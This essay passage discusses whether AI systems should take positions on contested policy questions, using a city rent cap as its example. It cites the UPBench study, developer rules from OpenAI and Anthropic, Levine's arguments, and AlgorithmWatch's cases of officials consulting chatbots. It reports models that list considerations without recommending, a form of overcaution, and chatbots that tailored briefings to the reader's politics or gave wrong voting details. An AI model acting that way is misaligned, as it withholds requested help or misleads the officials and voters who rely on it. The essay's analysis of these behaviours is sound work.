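An argument between models helps with factual errors mainly by showing the user what to check. If one model gives 5% as the share of flats that landlords in another city withdrew after a rent cap, and its opponent gives 15%, the user knows which figure to look up. A judge who just picks the model that sounds more convincing has not checked either figure. If both models give the same wrong figure, the debate does not alert the user to the error.

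Forecasts are harder, because two models can interpret every published study the same way and still give different forecasts of how many flats landlords will withdraw over the next ten years. The models can explain what each forecast assumes, and the user can reject an assumption that doesn't fit the city, but only later events will show which forecast was closer. Those events won't settle whether to favour present tenants or newcomers. A debate can make clear that the recommendation depends on this choice and present the best case for each side, but the council still has to decide by vote.

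## Whether an AI should take a position, and who answers for its advice

Before a city council votes on a rent cap, a member may ask an AI system which way to vote. Many systems reply with arguments for each side and no recommendation. A human planner who always did that would probably be fired. Unlike an AI system, though, a planner can also be fired for a bad recommendation.

### The planner's liability

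The last of Rittel and Webber's ten properties is that the planner has no right to be wrong. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they saw every solution in science as a hypothesis that others may refute. Scientists don't blame a colleague whose hypothesis fails, provided the colleague followed the rules. Planners, by contrast, try to improve the places where people live, so Rittel and Webber held them liable for the consequences of their actions.

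Taken literally, this standard is too strict. Nobody can fully test a plan, so even careful planners will sometimes be wrong. Forbidding failure also gives planners a reason to hide it, as Campbell's "trapped administrators" have. It is fairer to require planners to take care, say beforehand what would count as failure, and answer to the people they harm. Those people can question planners at a public meeting, go to court, or vote out the politician who hired them.

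None of these remedies works on an AI system. MacQuillan argues in *Public policymaking* that AI is never responsible because it is not "response-able", meaning that it cannot respond to the circumstances of the people it affects. He adds that nobody can be sure why a system produced a particular result, which leaves those people without due process. He points to Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, and to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. He thinks listening to those affected would have prevented both.

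Both scandals involved much simpler software than a chatbot, and people in government had chosen to use it. The scandals are a good reason to keep officials answerable, but they give less support to MacQuillan's broader conclusion that policymakers should reduce their dependence on large-scale computing.

If an AI system can't answer for its advice, the people who build the system or act on the advice have to. Developers leave much of this responsibility to users. Deloitte, for example, had to answer for the invented references in its Australian report. OpenAI (2025) notes in its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, that ChatGPT carries a general disclaimer asking users to check important facts. Such a disclaimer is reasonable for facts, which users can look up, but it doesn't help them with value judgements.

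### Models that list and do not choose

In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, the most direct study of how models handle planners' questions, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 405 scenarios. They built the test, UPBench, from examinations and teaching materials for Chinese and American planners. One failure they describe is "wickedness paralysis", in which a model faced with a conflict between legitimate values lists every consideration but takes no position.

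In Deng and colleagues' example, an applicant wants an exemption from a zoning rule, and the request sets neighbourhood preservation against affordable housing. The models' answers typically covered community character, housing supply, equity, property rights and precedent, then concluded that the decision should balance the interests of all stakeholders. The researchers think a professional planner would have made a reasoned recommendation and accepted responsibility for it.

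Deng and colleagues give little evidence for this pattern, though many people who have asked a chatbot about politics will recognise it. They don't report how often it occurred or in which models, and their appendix prints cases of two other failures but none of paralysis. The printed cases don't always fit their labels either. The one for "regulatory hallucination", which means inventing rules that do not exist, is a small model answering "true" to a false statement about Chinese towns.

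The scores do not measure paralysis either, as a look at the five levels of the test shows.

| Level | What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Pick the one correct statement | 89.6% |
| Understand | Pick all the correct statements | 55.3% |
| Apply | Use planning knowledge on a specific problem | 76.2% |
| Analyze | Decide whether a claim about planning is valid | 81.8% |
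| Evaluate | Supply the right technical term | 37.9% |

The "Evaluate" level tests terminology, although its name suggests that a model would have to weigh one value against another. One question describes a city with several loosely connected centres, and the correct answer is "multiple nuclei model". A planner could forget that term and still give excellent advice on where to build.

Few of the models were strong. Deng and colleagues tested 22 open-weight models, some of them tiny, and three inexpensive commercial ones: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers have since replaced all three. On the American "Evaluate" questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.7%, more than twice the overall average for that level.

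Tests of newer models mostly measure whether they treat political sides alike. According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic reported a score of 99% for three of its Claude 5.5 models on its own test of this kind. The website gave two of those models 36 pairs of mirror-image requests, and a judge from outside Anthropic found 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. The sample is small and the source is weak. Even a perfect score would not settle whether an AI should take a position, because a model can argue each side equally well on request and never recommend either.

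Some evidence suggests that models can take a side when a question requires it. The models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested, some of them recent, chose sides on multiple-choice questions. A model that doesn't take a side in a written answer may therefore still lean toward one.

Deng and colleagues put normative judgement in a "zone of persistent incapacity" and warn planning agencies not to delegate it to AI. This warning is in tension with their complaint, because an agency that followed it would want a model to set out the considerations and stop there.

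### What developers tell their models to do

Developers ask for much of this behaviour. OpenAI sorts questions by type in its Model Spec and gives examples of each.

| Type of question | OpenAI's example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Is the Earth flat? | Answer from the best-supported evidence |
| Moral or ethical | Should euthanasia be legal? | Present laws, norms and viewpoints without taking a stance |
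| Fundamental violation of human rights | Should slavery be legal? | State clearly that it is wrong |
| No valid opposing view | Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | Say yes |

These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) include clearer rules on false or unsupported premises, but none concern contested questions.

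Most policy questions combine the first two types. OpenAI's example is whether taxes on the wealthy should rise. The answer OpenAI labels "compliant" gives arguments for and against, then ends with the point that tax rates involve balancing revenue, economic effects and society's values. Deng and colleagues would call this answer paralysis.

OpenAI wants its assistant to stay neutral because it considers forming opinions a core part of human autonomy and wants the assistant to help humanity, not shape it. It concedes that this principle may be controversial, since a model may stay neutral about things that some people find morally wrong. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company does not want to rule on morality very broadly. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the company's evaluation of political bias counts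 it as a fault if ChatGPT acts as though it had political opinions of its own.

Reticence is only the default. A model should write a one-sided case if the user asks for one, such as an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can also instruct the model to take a position itself. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and when a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it answers "No". OpenAI acknowledges that this user may not know about the instruction. A model also may not avoid a subject because it is controversial, since OpenAI regards refusing to discuss it as an agenda too.

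In a passage on politics quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to lean towards balanced information and generally avoid unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. That passage alone does not rule out giving a recommendation when someone asks for one. Under *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), a business can switch off the default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for example to provide material for debate practice. Anthropic also warns on its web page for the constitution that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document.

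When an AI gives a user a balanced list of arguments, the list reflects the default the developer chose and is not evidence that the arguments are evenly matched.

### The case for holding back

An AI system that recommends the rent cap has to weigh tenants' interests against newcomers', though the result will not affect it. If the system only presents the arguments, it leaves this choice to the people affected.

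A human adviser is in the same position, but people consult many different human advisers. Suppose 2 million voters seek advice on a referendum and one in a hundred follows it against their first inclination. If they all ask the same AI system and it recommends voting yes, 20,000 people switch to yes. If each asks a different friend, and the friends are equally likely to favour either side, 20,000 people still change their minds, but the changes largely cancel out and the net shift will usually be under 300 votes (twice the square root of 20,000 is 283).

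So an opinion that would be harmless from a neighbour can decide a close vote when a popular system repeats it, even if the opinion is sensible. This gives developers a reason for caution that individual planners don't have. The example assumes that the system gives everyone the same recommendation. A system that matched its recommendation to each user's existing view would shift the total less but leave both sides more certain.

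### The case for recommending

People who ask for a recommendation usually know that the question has two sides. A council that hires a planner wants to know what the planner would recommend from experience, and it can still vote the other way. A planner who withholds that judgement leaves the council to do the part of the work it needed help with, even if holding back may look respectful.

A balanced list also requires judgement about which arguments to include, in what order, and at what length. OpenAI tells its models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how much evidence supports it, which takes a good deal of judgement. The models that almost stopped mentioning landlords after post-training narrowed the council's options without recommending anything.

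A model that avoids taking a position on values may also leave out facts. OpenAI's approved answer on taxes mentions "significant revenue" on one side and possible capital flight on the other, but gives no figure for either. A model could give the best available estimate of the revenue without taking a view on what is fair, and it should do so under OpenAI's own rule for factual questions.

A list of considerations also cannot turn out to be wrong. An adviser who has no right to be wrong can always stay safe by recommending nothing, but then nobody can learn from the advice or hold anyone accountable for it. If the adviser says, "Adopt the cap, because it will keep 400 families in their homes through next year," critics can dispute the forecast now and check it when the year ends.

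A system can also give conditional advice, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a proposal made in the discussion of the first Model Spec, recommends. If a rent cap would keep 400 families in their homes and leave 300 newcomers without a flat, the system could reply that the cap is better if the council gives each newcomer the same weight as each family, and worse if it gives each newcomer more than 1⅓ times that weight (400/300). The system then takes a position on everything that events could prove wrong, and the council still chooses the weights.

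Conditional advice works less well when a decision affects many groups. A council needs only one relative weight to compare the interests of two groups, but it needs four for tenants, newcomers, landlords, neighbours and taxpayers, and few councillors could say what theirs are. In that case, they may reasonably ask for a plain recommendation, provided that the system states the weights it used.

### Levine on AI as a social institution

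The political theorist Peter Levine doubts that AI's current reluctance to take positions will last. In *Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?*, Levine (2026) gives three reasons these problems are hard. Knowledge about a particular school system or city is hard to obtain, people have to choose what should happen as well as predict what would, and somebody needs the standing to decide. He wonders whether a large enough model might overcome the first difficulty.

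When asked whether AI could resolve wicked problems, ChatGPT replied that AI could optimise for values but could not legitimately choose them. Claude stressed that the people involved cannot agree on what the problem is. These two replies prove little, and they are about what one would expect given the developers' rules for their models.

Levine then asks what people are doing when they decide a question of value, and considers three views.

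On the first view, people want some things and hate others, and a policy is good for them if it gives them what they want. An AI system feels nothing, so it has no wants that count, and people who disagree must decide together. Levine objects that some people want very bad things, and that if the aim is to satisfy as many preferences as possible, a computer might be well suited to it. He also notes that nobody earns a living by having preferences, because employers pay decision makers for what they are supposed to know.

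On the second view, questions of value have right answers. If the right rule is to maximise total welfare, a computer could in principle apply it, perhaps with less bias than a person. But philosophers have not settled which rule is right. Levine also doubts that good moral reasoning follows a rule at all, since people seem to judge a school or a market as a whole rather than variable by variable.

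The third view is that every moral opinion is merely subjective, including the opinion that people should get what they want. If so, it would not matter who decided, and a council could leave the rent cap to a computer or roll a die. Levine replies that what people do clearly matters.

None of the three gives a secure reason to keep AI out. The first two each leave something for a computer to calculate, and the third removes any ground for objecting. Levine therefore looks for the difference by comparing AI with social institutions instead of with a human brain.

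Levine compares AI to institutions such as medicine, markets and law, which take in huge amounts of human knowledge and many human decisions, process them by rules, and produce results that no single person could have worked out. His closest parallel is the integrated assessment models that economists and climate scientists use to estimate the costs of carbon emissions. People made these models by combining thousands of findings, though nobody understands more than a tiny part of the whole. A language model also turns human text into new text by rules that people designed. Levine therefore expects AI to be able to handle uncertainty and disagreement about values, as other institutions do. He writes that if chatbots decline to settle wicked problems, it is because their makers have so far told them to.

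This fits the published rules better than the idea that AI cannot answer. It also changes the question from whether AI can answer to whether its rules are good. Levine suspects that they are worse than the rules of law, science or democracy, but he admits that he is biased and gives no argument for this view.

A patient can ask for a second opinion, a losing party can appeal, and economists can rerun a climate model with a different discount rate because its builders state the one they used. Someone who disagrees with how much weight a chatbot gave to newcomers' interests usually can't find out what that weight was, and has no body to appeal to. Developers could fix part of this problem by publishing more, and OpenAI and Anthropic have started by publishing rules for their models.

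Levine's main fear is how people will respond once AI systems answer wicked questions. He expects them to accept the answers, because their own are not clearly better and the AI's are immediate and cost little. People would then lose many jobs that consist of making decisions, and they would no longer be the ones who decide, which he thinks is valuable in itself.

Busy people already get opinions from parties, newspapers and relatives, and a voter facing a dozen ballot measures might decide more for herself with a good chatbot than without one. But when she takes a party's advice, she knows whose advice it is and what the party's aims are, which may be harder to tell with a chatbot.

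### Officials who consult chatbots

Some people in government already use chatbots to help them think. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* collects cases, mainly from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots, particularly Claude, for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. He asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects on the reply and asks again, usually four or five times.

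AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountable use of algorithms, asked a ministry for its minister's chatbot prompts under freedom of information rules. The ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, including one about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious".

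In the most consequential and least certain case, US officials may have used a chatbot to calculate tariffs. After the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that reproduced the figures, and several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove officials got the formula from a chatbot. The chatbots' answers included a warning that the formula was very simplistic, so if officials used one, they ignored a warning that should have stopped them.

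AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests with the kind of request an official might write. In one, it asked a chatbot to draft evidence-based briefings on AI regulation for two German politicians' offices and decide which position the evidence supported better. The chatbot chose strong regulation for the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and caution about regulation for the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat. It reported "medium" confidence both times.

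Besides the name, the two requests differed in the worries each office mentioned, and those worries alone may have reversed the verdict. AlgorithmWatch adds that similar changes sometimes had no effect. Still, a chatbot that takes a position may adopt the reader's position, and an official who passes the briefing on could mistake it for an independent assessment.

A second test changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. A model rated the argument 0.78 out of 1 when the source was a university economics institute, and 0.58 when it was the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated it as implausible that the foundation would argue this way. Many people would draw the opposite conclusion, that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent. An official who checked every fact in the answer would not have discovered that the source affected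 the rating.

Anthropic's constitution includes a test to help Claude judge whether someone is gaining or using power legitimately, and the test is also useful when officials consult an AI. The test covers whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the power to account, and whether those involved act openly. A minister who consults a chatbot can pass the first two parts, because he holds office lawfully and voters can remove his government. He fails the third if his ministry will not disclose what he asked.

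### Voters before the November 2026 elections

Voters have used AI in a similar way. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections.

People seem to ask AI for material on political questions more often than for a verdict. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01%, or roughly one election conversation in fifty, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. This figure is imprecise because it represents at most about 25 conversations in the whole sample. It also comes from one company, whose users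 may differ from other people.

If it is broadly right, the dispute over whether a chatbot should recommend a candidate affects few voters directly. More voters ask where the candidates stand on an issue, and the chatbot then persuades them through the facts it selects.

Chatbots also made mistakes on questions with accepted answers. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) described a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reported similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

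A voter can check a polling date with the election office in a minute. If she doesn't check and misses the vote as a result, she alone bears the consequences, regardless of any disclaimer on the AI's answer.

### Who has to justify the decision

Government guidance generally keeps responsibility with officials. According to AlgorithmWatch, the British government's AI Playbook requires "meaningful human control at the right stages" and tells officials to review and validate what AI produces. Germany's federal guidelines call for human oversight and traceable results, but let each authority decide which steps it can hand to AI without losing traceability. They also advise officials to try several prompts for the same task.

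AlgorithmWatch objects that such rules seldom explain what oversight consists of. An official who skims a briefing and approves it technically meets a requirement to keep a human in the loop. Reviewers usually look for false statements and discrimination, so they would miss an answer that is accurate but slanted. A single reviewer also cannot tell whether twenty colleagues have received the same slanted answer and mistaken it for a consensus.

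Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to make their staff AI-literate. AlgorithmWatch warned that a proposed amendment, the Digital Omnibus, could shift this duty to national governments and the European Commission, which would only have to promote AI literacy. Trained staff may ask better questions, but the duty does not establish who is accountable for a bad decision.

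Switzerland's competence network for AI goes further than the British and German guidance by requiring officials to be able to justify, at any time, a decision based on the results of generative AI. For the rent cap, an official would have to explain why the forecast of 400 families is credible and why a newcomer should count for no more than 1⅓ tenants, rather than just say that the system recommended it. AlgorithmWatch still wants to see how this will work in practice, and suggests that officials record how they challenged or accepted the choices in an AI system's draft.

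An official could have the chatbot write the justification too. The council can't detect this from a written record alone, so it should also question the official in person, in a meeting that tenants and home seekers can attend.
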